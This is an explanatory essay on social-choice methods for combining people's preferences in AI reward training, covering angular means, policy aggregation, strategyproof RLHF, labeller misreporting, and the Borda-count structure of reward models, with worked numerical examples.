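| | Bluntness weight | Brevity weight | Majority agrees | Minority agrees | Contested pairs the minority wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's own weights | 1 | 0 | 100% | 6% | 0% |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.99 | 0.13 | 96% | 10% | 4% |
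| Angular mean | 0.63 | 0.78 | 72% | 34% | 30% |

With two groups, the angular mean always decides contested pairs in each group's favour in exact proportion to its size. Using the weights of one person drawn at random would give each group the same agreement on average as the angular mean does, but a single draw would decide every contested pair. The angular mean spreads the minority's wins over many decisions.

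Baharav and colleagues prove that, for any number of groups, a group making up a share p of the population agrees with the angular mean on at least a share p of all pairs. They do this by showing that the angular mean is never more than (1 − p) × 180° from the group's arrow. If it were further away, a point on the group's other side, along the circle through both arrows, would have a smaller total squared angle, so the angular mean could not be the minimum.

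This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. It counts all pairs, including those on which everyone agrees. It is also easy to satisfy when no group is larger than half the population. Ranking replies by a feature that nobody cares about would satisfy it, since everyone would agree with that ranking on about half of the pairs.

The compromise in the chatbot example works partly in this way. Neither group cares much about brevity, yet the angular mean gives it more weight than bluntness. The angular mean is also unstable when groups are nearly opposite. If the thirty slightly preferred long replies, with a brevity weight of −0.17, the angular mean's brevity weight would change from 0.78 to −0.78, while the arithmetic mean's would change only from 0.13 to −0.13.

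### Where the guarantee stops

The proof assumes spherically symmetric items, meaning an item's feature vector is equally likely to point in any direction. Baharav and colleagues consider this natural in many settings and give percentile scores on independent features as an example. That example doesn't quite work, because such scores fill a square or cube, which has corners. Independent features are spherically symmetric only if they are normally distributed with equal spread.

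Real outputs could be much further from symmetry. If a chatbot's replies differed only in bluntness, the angular mean would always rank them as the seventy do, because it gives bluntness a positive weight. Baharav and colleagues tested milder asymmetry by drawing items mostly along one axis, and found that the angular mean stayed proportional on real preference data.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many decisions. Ideally, each group would get its share within every batch, a set of items that the system ranks together, such as several draft replies to one question. Baharav and colleagues prove that no fixed list of weights can ensure this, even if it only has to hold for the average batch. In some batches, the items differ almost only in one feature. A fixed list ranks them in one direction, so if two groups disagree about that feature, one of them loses every pair. The shortfall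 shrinks as batches get larger, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of items.

Rules without fixed weights can do better. Proportional Sequential Borda, which Patrick Lederer proposed in 2025, builds a new ranking for each batch. It puts the Borda winner first, reduces the influence of the people who contributed most to that win, then repeats this for the next place. According to *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026), the rule guarantees that each of n voters agrees with the ranking on at least 1/n of the pairs, rounded down. Ten items make 45 pairs, so with more than 45 voters, no individual is guaranteed any. But a group of 30 per cent with identical preferences would be guaranteed 13 pairs.

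### Tests on three datasets

Baharav and colleagues compared the rules on three sets of real preferences. The first was the Moral Machine data, with each of 137 countries as one voter. In the second, 404 people compared patients waiting for a kidney, and in the third, 19 people compared organisations that could receive donated food.

On the original data, the choice of rule made almost no difference. The arithmetic and angular means were never more than 1.2° apart, while the average angle between two voters was 21° for the Moral Machine, 57° for kidneys and 62° for food donations. Under either mean, the voter who fared worst agreed with the ranking of about 81 per cent of pairs for the Moral Machine, 33 per cent for kidneys and 58 per cent for food donations.

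The researchers then kept only the two features in each dataset that divided voters most, such as alcoholism and criminal record for kidney patients. This left some voters with almost exactly opposite preferences. The researchers report agreement as a multiple of each voter's proportional share. The next table converts the figures for the voter who fared worst back into percentages of pairs.

| Dataset, two features | Proportional share | Arithmetic mean | Angular mean | Borda | Proportional Sequential Borda |
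|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 3.3% | 22% |
| Kidneys | 0.25% | 0.07% | 0.8% | 2.7% | 19% |
| Food donations | 5.3% | 10% | 15% | 9% | 30% |

The arithmetic mean falls below the proportional share in two of the three datasets, and the angular mean never does. But in the kidney dataset, the angular mean only raises the worst-off voter's agreement from 0.07 to 0.8 per cent, so that voter still disagrees with more than 99 per cent of the rankings. When each voter counts as a separate group, a proportional share is tiny, so the guarantee protects almost nobody.

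The angular mean did better in a harder test that used small samples of voters from widely separated clusters. As the samples grew, the worst-off voter's agreement stayed roughly constant under the angular mean, but under the arithmetic mean and Borda it fell roughly in line with that voter's share of the sample.

Developers probably don't need the angular mean if people's weights are fairly similar, which they can check by measuring the angles. If people fall into opposed camps, the angular mean is a clear improvement on averaging, but Proportional Sequential Borda protects individuals far better. But Proportional Sequential Borda has no weights to publish in advance, and it needs everyone's preferences each time it ranks a batch.

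### Voting on whole policies

All these methods need a convention for making people's weights comparable. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, point out that doubling one person's rewards can change which policy has the highest total reward, even though that person's favourite policy stays the same. A policy here specifies how likely a system is to take each action in each situation. The researchers use only people's rankings of policies, which don't depend on the scale of anyone's rewards.

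There are infinitely many policies, so a policy's Borda score can't be the number of policies a person ranks below it. Alamdari and colleagues use volume instead. They describe a policy by how often the system would be in each situation and take each action there. The possible combinations of these frequencies form a solid with flat sides. A person's expected reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies, as in the linear model. A person's rating of a policy is the fraction of the solid's volume taken up by policies they like less.

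Suppose a system receives only one kind of borderline request, and a policy is the share of these requests that the system refuses. Sixty-five people want it never to refuse, and 35 want it always to refuse. If the policy is to refuse 35 per cent of requests, the 65 rate that policy at 65 per cent and the 35 rate it at 35 per cent. The main rules give the following results.

| Rule | Chosen policy | Share refused |
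|---|---|---|
| Borda | Highest total rating | 0% |
| Approval at 90% | Most people rating it at 90% or more | 0–10% |
| Quantile fairness | Highest rating from the least satisfied person | 50% |
| Proportional veto core | No group of x% of people all prefer more than (100 − x)% of policies to it | 35% |

Borda and approval follow the majority. The veto core gives the same compromise as the median with evenly spaced fixed values. Quantile fairness does not depend on the size of the groups, so it would give 50 per cent even if only one person wanted refusals.

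Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always gets a rating of at least 1/e, or about 37 per cent, from everyone. The solid's centre of mass is such a policy, and no higher figure can be guaranteed in general. But the centre doesn't depend on what people want, so their algorithm searches for the policy with the highest minimum rating. The veto core also always contains at least one policy. To find one, each of n people in turn cuts away the part of the solid they like least, about 1/n of the original volume, and any policy left at the end is in the veto core.

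Measuring volume brings back the problem of near-duplicates. Suppose the designers list two refusals with slightly different wording, and nobody cares which one the system uses. The policies now form a triangle instead of a line, and more of its area lies where refusals are frequent. Policies that refuse at most a share p of requests used to fill a fraction p of the space, but now fill only p². The quantile-fair policy therefore refuses 71 per cent of requests instead of 50, and the veto core moves from 35 to 59 per cent. These results change even though nobody's preferences have, so whoever writes the list of actions has considerable power over them.

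Some of these rules are also very hard to compute. Finding the plurality winner among policies is NP-hard, and so is finding the approval winner if people approve only policies they rate above 7/8. For plurality, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a reasonably close approximation unless P equals NP. Nobody had settled how hard Borda is. In practice, Alamdari and colleagues use standard optimisation software, with one yes-or-no variable per person for approval.

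They tested the rules on a simulated inspector who can visit one of five warehouses at a time. Ten simulated people cared about different warehouses and had reward functions of very different sizes. Maximising total reward almost ignored one person, while quantile fairness gave the most equal results, followed by Borda. The test favoured rules that ignore the size of rewards, because the experimenters had chosen the sizes at random. Ignoring size would have been a fault if larger rewards had reflected stronger needs.

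With 243 situations and six actions, sampling random policies took up to two hours, and each rule then ran in under ten minutes. Alamdari and colleagues say that going beyond thousands of people, situations or actions will need better algorithms. A chatbot's situations include every conversation it could have, so for now the method seems better suited to a short list of refusal rates than to a whole language model.

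### When some disagreements matter more than others

Proportional agreement gives every pair of replies equal weight, so a pair that differs slightly in tone counts as much as a pair in which only one reply explains how to make a weapon. A minority could therefore win its full share of pairs and still lose nearly all the pairs it cares about.

In the linear model, the gap between two scores shows how much a pair matters to someone. Adding up these gaps over random pairs gives the share of a person's total stake that goes their way:

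(1 + cos(angle)) / 2

Under the angular mean, the thirty people in the chatbot example win 34 per cent of all pairs but only 26 per cent of their stake, because their two scores tend to be close in the pairs they win. The seventy win 72 per cent of pairs and 81 per cent of their stake. For the thirty to win 30 per cent of their stake, the result would have to lie about 56° from the majority instead of 51°. The calculation compares each person's wins only with their own total, so nobody has to decide whose points are worth more.

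Work on elections with several winners has moved in the same direction. *A General Theory of Proportionality with Additive Utilities* (2026) extends a measure of how well a result serves a group, originally designed for approval ballots, to people who value candidates by different amounts.

Accounting for how much each person has at stake doesn't settle whether proportionality is the right aim. Seventy people prefer the majority's own weights to the angular mean, so choosing the angular mean overrules a majority. The best argument for accepting this is that a reward model makes the same trade-offs repeatedly, and under majority rule the same thirty people would be overruled almost every time. With the angular mean they get their way some of the time, which is worth something to them for settings like tone or length.

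A partial win is worth much less when a feature has to be consistent to be useful. People who want a system never to explain how to make a weapon gain little if it refuses 30 per cent of the time, since anyone can ask again. People who think the information is harmless would still be annoyed by the refusals. It therefore seems better to decide such features separately from the weighted sum, and to use proportional weights only where a partial win has some value.

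## Misreported preferences in reward training

To combine people's reward weights, developers usually infer them from comparisons rather than asking for them directly. People called labellers see pairs of replies and say which is better, and developers look for the weights that best explain their answers. Labellers who know this can answer as if they had different weights.

The Bradley–Terry model, the usual model of how labellers choose between replies, assumes that people answer more consistently when they care more. Under this model, a labeller who scores one reply a point higher than another picks it 73 per cent of the time, or 95 per cent if the gap is three points. A labeller can therefore exaggerate how much they care by picking their preferred reply more consistently than their true scores warrant.

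### How one labeller can change the result

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that two existing methods for labellers with diverse preferences can reward misreporting. One of them, Pessimistic Social Welfare, searches for the policy with the highest total score. For example, the system might have to choose between two replies when one labeller cares only about detail and another only about warmth.

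| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Detail | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Warmth | 0.5 | 0 |
| First labeller's true score | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Second labeller's true score | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Honest total** | 1 | 0.75 |
| First labeller's score when pretending to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| **Total after the lie** | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The first labeller gets reply B by pretending to dislike warmth as much as they like detail. The same lie works against the other method, MaxMin-RLHF, which looks for the policy that is best for the least satisfied labeller. If the second labeller values detail and warmth equally, this method leads to reply A when both labellers answer honestly, but to reply B when the first one lies.

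The damage can be much larger when the liar exaggerates about a feature that nobody cares about, as in another of their examples. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that ten labellers care only about accuracy, with a weight of 0.1 each, and an eleventh cares only about formality, with a weight of 1. Reply A has 9.9 points of accuracy. Reply B has 0.1 points of formality and 10 points of emoji. The honest totals are 9.9 for A and 0.1 for B. If the eleventh labeller answers as if they cared only about emoji, with a weight of 1, B appears to be worth 10 and wins. The eleventh labeller gains 0.1 from the lie, and the other ten together lose the full 9.9 they would have had from A.

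This trick works only if the ten have weak preferences. If the organisers first scale everyone's weights to the same length, A's total rises to 99 and the lie fails. Scaling doesn't stop the lie about warmth, though, because B still wins 0.53 to 0.5.

### The factor-of-k bound

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, with k labellers, any strategyproof method (one in which no labeller can gain by lying) can end up with only 1/k of the total welfare that the best policy would give.

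The proof gives every possible reply its own feature. People's weights can then express any ranking of the replies, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. A strategyproof method therefore has to follow one fixed labeller or choose between two fixed replies. Suppose it follows one labeller out of a hundred, who scores reply A at 1 and reply B at 0.99. The other 99 score B at 1 and A at almost 0. The method picks A, whose scores add up to about 1, although B's add up to almost 100.

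Choosing the labeller at random doesn't help. Suppose all hundred labellers have different favourites and B is everyone's close second. Whichever favourite is chosen has a total of about 1, while B again has almost 100.

This is a worst case, and it assumes that preferences can take any form. On a single caution scale, the median is strategyproof, and using it to get honest reports doesn't reduce overall welfare if people mind each point of distance from their preferred setting equally.

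### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore restrict the problem and propose an algorithm that is approximately strategyproof. It has four steps:

1. For each labeller, find the weights that make their answers most likely.
2. Around each estimate, draw a confidence set, a region that very probably contains the weights the labeller answered with. More comparisons make it smaller.
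3. Take one list of weights from each region and find the median for each feature separately. Doing this for every possible selection gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each policy by the worst result it could have under any of these medians, and choose the policy whose worst result is best.

Suppose three labellers' estimated weights for humour are −0.4, 0.1 and 0.8, each with a margin of error of 0.2. The median could be between −0.1 and 0.3. Because either more or less humour might do harm, the algorithm leaves humour in the middle of its range. If more comparisons reduce the margin to 0.05, the median is clearly positive, and the algorithm sets humour to the maximum.

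The example also shows why the protection is only approximate. With the wide margin, the middle labeller can answer as if their weight were 0.5. The median is then at least 0.3, and they get the humour they want. They gain only by overstating a real preference, since pretending to dislike humour could only hurt them. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that such overstatements don't weaken their guarantee on total welfare.

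With probability 1 − δ, the most that a labeller can gain by misreporting is

constant × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeller. The factor κ is large if the comparisons leave some of the model's possible behaviour untested. κ has to account for everything the model might do, because a labeller's lie could lead to almost any policy. Labellers can't influence κ, since they don't choose the pairs.

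Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves this limit. Total welfare requires far more data, because one part of the possible loss grows in proportion to k/√n. With a hundred labellers instead of ten, each would have to answer a hundred times as many comparisons to keep that part the same.

The guarantee assumes linear rewards and a policy that can set every feature independently, anywhere within its range. Each feature is then a separate decision, and labellers have nothing to gain by misreporting their preference on one feature to influence another. The two replies above violate the independence assumption, because the only way to get more detail is to give up warmth. Real replies often have similar trade-offs, such as thoroughness against brevity.

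When its estimates are precise, the algorithm amounts to a majority vote on whether each feature should be at its maximum or its minimum. It can't choose a moderate amount of humour, because a linear score never peaks in the middle. To make it choose a moderate caution level, someone would have to define a feature such as closeness to level 5.

Separate votes can also produce a result that everyone dislikes. Suppose three equally large groups have these weights:

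| Group | Humour | Emoji | Slang |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 1 |

For each feature, two of the three groups want more of it, so the algorithm sets all three features to the maximum. If each feature ranges from −1 to 1, every group then scores −1, whereas every group would score 1 with all three at the minimum. This is the most extreme possible case of a minority winner, because all the labellers prefer the same alternative to the algorithm's choice.

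This example also limits the claim by Kleine Buening and colleagues that the algorithm approaches the best policy as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow. Their proof relies on the median weight approaching the mean, which happens when the population is symmetrical. Here the median stays at 1 and the mean at −1/3, however many people join.

### Impact space

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, leave aside the problem of estimating weights and ask how to combine the weights people report. They describe a model by its effects in use. For each query, here a choice between two replies, they take the difference between the replies' features and multiply it by how far the model's choice departs from a coin flip. The average over all queries is the model's impact vector:

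impact = average of [feature difference × (probability of choosing the first reply − ½)]

The vector lists how much more of each feature the model delivers than a coin flip would. A person's score for a reply is a weighted sum of its features, so their average gain over coin flips is the same weighted sum of the impacts:

welfare = weight 1 × impact 1 + weight 2 × impact 2 + …

Welfare is therefore linear in the impact vector, but not in the model's weights, because doubling the weights can't double a probability that is already near 1. The possible impact vectors form a solid with flat sides, which Wojtowicz and colleagues call the impact space, so finding the highest total welfare is a standard linear optimisation problem.

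This example uses the seventy people who want bluntness and don't care about brevity, and the thirty with weights of −0.98 for bluntness and 0.17 for brevity. Each query offers two replies, which differ by two points of bluntness in half of the queries and by two points of brevity in the other half. People who don't care about the difference vote at random. The table compares three ways of choosing a model.

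| Rule | Chooses the blunter reply | Chooses the briefer reply | Welfare of each of the 70 | Welfare of each of the 30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total welfare | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | −0.41 | 22.9 |
| Random dictatorship | 70% | 65% | 0.20 | −0.17 | 8.9 |
| Highest total with nobody below zero | 59% | 100% | 0.09 | 0 | 6.1 |

A negative number means that a person would be better off with coin flips.

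### Voting by query and random dictatorship

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a rule is strategyproof if it decides each query by a vote and an extra vote for a reply never makes the model less likely to choose it. A person's welfare is a sum over queries, and each of their votes affects only one term. Voting for the reply they prefer can never lower that term. If they report their weights honestly, their vote goes to the reply they prefer on every query. Exaggerating the weights changes nothing, because only the direction of a vote counts.

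In the example with detail and warmth, the first labeller already votes for reply B, so pretending to dislike warmth gains them nothing.

A random dictatorship draws one person by lot and uses their weights for everyone. It is strategyproof because a person's report counts only if they are drawn, and honest weights then serve them best. On average, it chooses each reply with a probability equal to its share of the votes. In the example above, the model picks the blunter reply 70 per cent of the time.

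Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the lottery, which would leave a permanent decision to luck, is unnecessary. A single fixed model can give everyone the same expected welfare, exactly or as closely as the organisers like, because every point inside the impact space corresponds to some model. The compromise comes from randomness in the model's responses, so it suits tone better than refusals.

Random dictatorship is also not always the best strategyproof choice. A majority vote on each query would choose the blunter and briefer replies every time, giving the highest total in the table. But if each query concerned only humour, emoji or slang, majority voting would choose more of all three, leaving every group worse off than coin flips would. Random dictatorship would choose more of each feature only two thirds of the time, so every group would lose less but still do worse than with coin flips.

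In general, random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best total. This happens when a few people care strongly about something and most people slightly prefer the opposite.

Ordinary RLHF, which pools all comparisons without recording who made them, can work like these rules. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that it amounts to a vote on each query and is strategyproof if labellers always pick the reply they prefer and training and use involve the same queries. If labellers answer with Bradley–Terry randomness, everyone gains by answering more consistently than they honestly would. Both results apply to a model that reproduces the probabilities fitted to the labels, not to one trained further towards the highest-scoring replies.

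### Limits on harm

Organisers can limit harm by setting a minimum welfare for each person. Because welfare is linear, each minimum excludes everything on one side of a flat boundary in the impact space, and the rule then selects the highest total welfare from what remains. A minimum of zero can always be met, since a model that flips coins meets it. Organisers can also require that nobody does worse than under random dictatorship, or that nobody loses more than 5 per cent of the most they could have gained.

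Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such limits work by giving more weight to the people who would otherwise fall below them. In the table's last row, each of the thirty people counts about 2.4 times as much as each of the seventy. A limit can also apply to a group's average weights, but then some members can do badly as long as others do well enough to offset this.

These rules protect people from harm but don't ensure that they report honestly. The rules still maximise a total of reported scores, and a person who overstates their losses may get the extra weight. An organiser may therefore have to choose between protecting people from harm and protecting against misreporting.

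### The measured cost

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated preferences from real choices in four areas: which patient should get a kidney, who should receive donated food, which language-model reply is better, and whom a self-driving car should spare in a trolley problem. They calculated how far total welfare under an equal-chance random dictatorship would fall below the maximum. The average majority is the share of people on the larger side of a typical query.

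| Choices | Welfare lost | Average majority | Unseen answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 83% | 87.8% |
| Language-model replies | 26.0% | 80% | 74.5% |
| Food distribution | 31.0% | 76% | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 71% | 60.1% |

The loss grows as people disagree more. The figure for trolley problems is the least reliable, because the estimated preferences predicted people's other answers only slightly better than chance. Errors in the estimates could look like disagreement and inflate the loss. The food data come from only 19 people, compared with 2,387 for the language-model data.

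On the language-model data, some people were worse off under each of the highest-total rule, ordinary RLHF and random dictatorship than they would have been with coin flips. Limits on harm prevented this but lowered average welfare, and stricter limits lowered it more. Most of that loss came from protecting a small number of people.

The percentages probably overstate how much is lost by getting people to report honestly, because they compare random dictatorship with a total that organisers can reach only if everyone reports honestly anyway. If people exaggerate, adding up their reported weights will usually fall short of that total. Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't measure the shortfall or test majority voting by query, which might lose less than random dictatorship.

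Kleine Buening and colleagues' pessimistic median algorithm needs many comparisons from every labeller and features that a model can adjust independently, and it can give very poor results in lopsided populations. Unlike the impact-space results, it accounts for noisy answers. It seems workable for a handful of independent style features, but voting by query is the better starting point for whole replies with built-in trade-offs.

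Neither approach prevents manipulation by the organisers. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, points out that besides tactical voting, designers can manipulate the result by deciding whose preferences to include, asking loaded questions or picking a counting rule that suits them. In a random dictatorship, whoever recruits the labellers largely determines the result.

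### Do real labellers misreport?

Some people try to steer what an AI system learns. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Those users were anonymous members of the public, and paid labellers may behave differently.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested whether people choose differently when their choices train an AI. Participants accepted or rejected offers to split $10, and a rejection left both sides with nothing. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would meet later, and did not tell 103 others this. The first group rejected more of the offers of $3 or less. In a second experiment, people did the same even when only others would meet the AI.

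In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) found the same shift across five experiments. It persisted when participants repeated the task knowing their answers no longer trained anything.

These people changed their answers because an AI was learning from them, but they may not have done so strategically. In Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, some participants trained an AI that would later respond to proposals, including their own. A selfish participant should have accepted unfair offers to teach the AI to accept them too, but participants rejected them. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool notes that the researchers hadn't asked about motives and that people may have followed their natural dislike of unfair offers.

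It's also debatable whether this is misreporting. If someone would accept 2 dollars for themselves but wants an AI to be fair, rejecting the offer more accurately reports the preference that matters for training.

Careless answers may be a bigger problem than strategic ones. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people checking an AI's annotations had a weak tendency to overlook errors, which saved them work. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that labellers didn't notice when researchers swapped their stated preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that leaving out the most inconsistent labellers reversed the majority's judgment of harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

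None of these studies found paid labellers lying to steer a model, so the case for strategyproof training rests mainly on what people could do if they had a stake in the result, as they would in a public vote on an AI system's values.

Strategyproof rules don't make people pay attention. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes older methods that use payments to encourage truthful answers even when nobody can check them directly. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. Repeating some questions is a cheaper precaution. In the kidney data, people contradicted themselves on 6.9 per cent of repeated questions.

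## Reward models trained on pooled comparisons

Honest and careful labellers can still disagree, and standard reward training has no step where anyone decides how to combine their judgements. Developers usually pool everyone's comparisons without tracking who made them, then fit one reward model to them all. Fitting turns the conflicting comparisons into a single ranking, which under ideal conditions is the ranking a Borda count would produce.

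### From comparisons to scores

Labellers pick the better of two replies to the same prompt, developers fit the reward model to these choices, and they then train the language model to write replies with higher scores. The fitting relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a labeller picks reply A over reply B is

1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Developers look for the scores that make the labellers' actual choices most likely. This is the same as minimising a loss, added up over all comparisons:

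log(1 + e^(score of rejected reply − score of chosen reply))

Each comparison pushes the chosen reply's score up and the rejected reply's score down. When labellers disagree about a pair, their choices push the scores in opposite directions. The formula has only one score per reply, so the fit treats this disagreement as random error.

### Why the ranking is a Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a reward model's learned scores rank replies by their Borda counts if the model is trained on unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and can give each reply any score. Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematics to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments.

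The loss reaches its minimum when no small change to any score would reduce it. For each reply, this happens when

average predicted win rate = average observed win rate

If the model predicted too few wins for a reply, raising its score would lower the loss. The predicted win rate against a given pool of replies always rises with the score, so a reply that wins more often must have a higher score. A reply's average win rate is its Borda total on a different scale, so ranking replies by score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda total.

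Suppose a chatbot answers a borderline request equally often at levels 3, 4, 5 and 9, and the hundred people in the caution example always pick the reply they prefer. Reward training then gives these scores, shifted so that they average zero:

| Level | Average win rate against the others | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43% | −0.22 |
| 4 | 62% | 0.37 |
| 5 | 60% | 0.32 |
| 9 | 35% | −0.47 |

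Level 4 gets the highest score, although 58 people prefer level 5. The scores imply that people pick level 4 over level 5 in 51 per cent of comparisons, but the true figure is 42 per cent.

The gap between the two scores is tiny, but the last step of training can magnify it. Developers limit how far the language model may move from its starting point. In the ideal case, the result is

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(t × score)

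where a larger t allows more movement. If the model starts out equally likely to answer at levels 4 and 5, level 4 becomes 4 per cent more likely than level 5 when t is 1, and about 70 times as likely when t is 100.

### Strong preferences and mixed instructions

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that a reply's Borda count is an average of percentiles. For each person, it takes the share of the compared replies that they like less, and then averages these shares over everyone. How much someone likes a reply therefore matters only through the number of other replies it overtakes. Here is an example from their proofs:

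| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from 60% of people | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Score from 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Score from 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Average score** | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| **Borda count** | 57% | 60% | 33% |

Reply A has the highest average score, and 60 per cent of people prefer it to each of the others. Reward training still puts B first, because B beats C by a wider margin than A does.

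Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking does match the ranking by average score if people's opinions vary in the same way around every reply's average. Borda count favours replies that no group strongly objects to. Halpern and colleagues mention the usual criticism that this lets bland answers beat distinctive ones.

Disagreement in the pool can also come from the instructions given to labellers. Anthropic published a dataset in which labellers judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, and tested all three on jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52.4 per cent of cases, the harmlessness model in 3.7 per cent, and the combined model in 25.1 per cent.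 The combined model's level of caution therefore depends on the mix of labels, although nobody chose a weight for it.

To fix this, the researchers estimated a range of possible scores for each reply and judged the reply by the low end of its range. The best version cut the 25.1 per cent figure to 13.4 per cent. It agreed with labellers about which harmless reply was more helpful 66.2 per cent of the time, down from 68.2 per cent.

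### Taking a majority vote first

Many developers ask several people about each pair and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, fitting a reward model to such labels replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win by majority. In the caution example, level 5 wins three contests, level 4 two, level 3 one and level 9 none. A majority-preferred option always comes first under this rule because it wins every contest.

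This works only if the panels are large enough to reflect the whole population. Although 58 per cent of people prefer level 5 to level 4, a majority of a random panel of three prefers level 5 only 62 per cent of the time. If many such panels label the pairs, level 4 still has the higher average win rate, at 66 per cent to level 5's 65. With panels of five, level 5 leads by 69 per cent to 68.

Pooled comparisons therefore contain enough information to find level 5, and a developer could also find it by counting the head-to-head results, without training a model. They can't support every voting rule, though. Plurality requires each person's first choice, which is lost when the comparisons are pooled.

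### Answers that crowd together

A language model often writes many versions of the same answer. A reply's Borda count is its average win rate against the pool, so it depends on how often the model happened to write each kind of reply.

Suppose the pool contains 60 drafts, with 10 at level 3, 20 at level 4, 20 at level 5 and 10 at level 9. People choose at random between two drafts at the same level. The model then writes 10 more drafts at level 3 that reword the existing 10.

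| Average win rate | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 60 drafts | 40.5% | 54.5% | **56.5%** | 37.5% |
| Ten more at level 3 | 41.9% | **57.9%** | 56.7% | 37.1% |

The winner changes from level 5 to level 4, although nobody has changed their mind. The extra drafts help level 4 because it beats level 3 by more than level 5 does. In general, adding many similar answers helps whichever answer beats them by the largest margin. Someone who wants a less cautious system could exploit this by adding many very permissive replies to the pool, even if hardly anyone likes them.

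Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count fails independence of clones. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapt the test to reward training, where near-duplicates are more common than exact copies. They call a method robust to approximate clones if, for any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding a reply within ε of an existing one has these effects:

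- The new reply and the existing one get scores within δ of each other.
- No reply that was already in the pool changes its score by more than δ.

The definition assumes enough comparisons for the observed win rates to match those of the whole population. Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard reward training does not satisfy this definition, even when the added reply is an exact copy. Developers can merge exact copies before training, but not replies that differ slightly.

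The proposed repair gives each reply a weight, equal to the share of the space of possible answers that is nearer to it than to any other reply in the pool. Training then multiplies the loss for each comparison by the weights of both replies. A near-duplicate takes most of its weight from the reply it resembles, so the rest of the pool hardly notices. The learned ranking follows a weighted win rate:

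sum over all replies in the pool of (that reply's weight × share of people who prefer this reply to it)

On a caution scale from 0 to 10, everything below 3.5 is nearest to level 3, so the drafts at level 3 share a weight of 0.35 whether there are ten or twenty of them. Level 4 has a weight of 0.10, level 5 has 0.25 and level 9 has 0.30. Level 4 now wins in both cases, with 62.3 per cent against 58.1 per cent for level 5.

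The weights make the result stable, but the winner is still a minority winner and depends on where the scale ends. If the organisers decide that no acceptable system is below level 2.5 and start the scale there, level 3's region shrinks from 3.5 points to 1, and level 5 wins by 58.1 per cent to 57.1.

For written answers, developers also have to choose a measure of distance. They usually compare embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text's meaning. Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only for the chosen measure. It also depends on people's preferences changing gradually with distance. Two replies that differ only in the word "not" could have similar embeddings, yet people might strongly prefer one of them.

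Procaccia and colleagues tested the weighted loss on descriptions of Paris that GPT-4o mini had written about food, art or romance. The same model played three types of visitor with different tastes and chose between the descriptions. For a second dataset, the researchers added descriptions focused on restaurants, which were close to those about food. Under standard training, this moved the highest average score from romance to art, because 70 per cent of the visitors preferred art to food and only 40 per cent preferred romance to food. The weighted loss gave roughly the same scores on both datasets. The test used only one prompt and simulated labellers, and Procaccia and colleagues say it doesn't show how often near-duplicates cause trouble in practice.

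### Scores built from a few features

The link to the Borda count assumes that every reply can have any score. But a real reward model has to score replies that nobody has compared, so it computes scores from features. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that when these scores are weighted sums of features, the model can reverse a preference that everyone shares. This holds for the Bradley–Terry loss and nearly all other convex losses, which developers prefer because they are easy to minimise.

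Suppose 70 of 100 people give warmth a weight of 1 and detail a weight of 3. The other 30 dislike warmth, giving it a weight of −3, and give detail a weight of 1. Each person compares every pair of four replies and always picks the one they prefer.

| Reply | Warmth | Detail | Score for the 70 | Score for the 30 | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 5 | −5 | 1.29 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 0.677 |
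| C | 0.99 | 1.02 | 4.05 | −1.95 | 0.672 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

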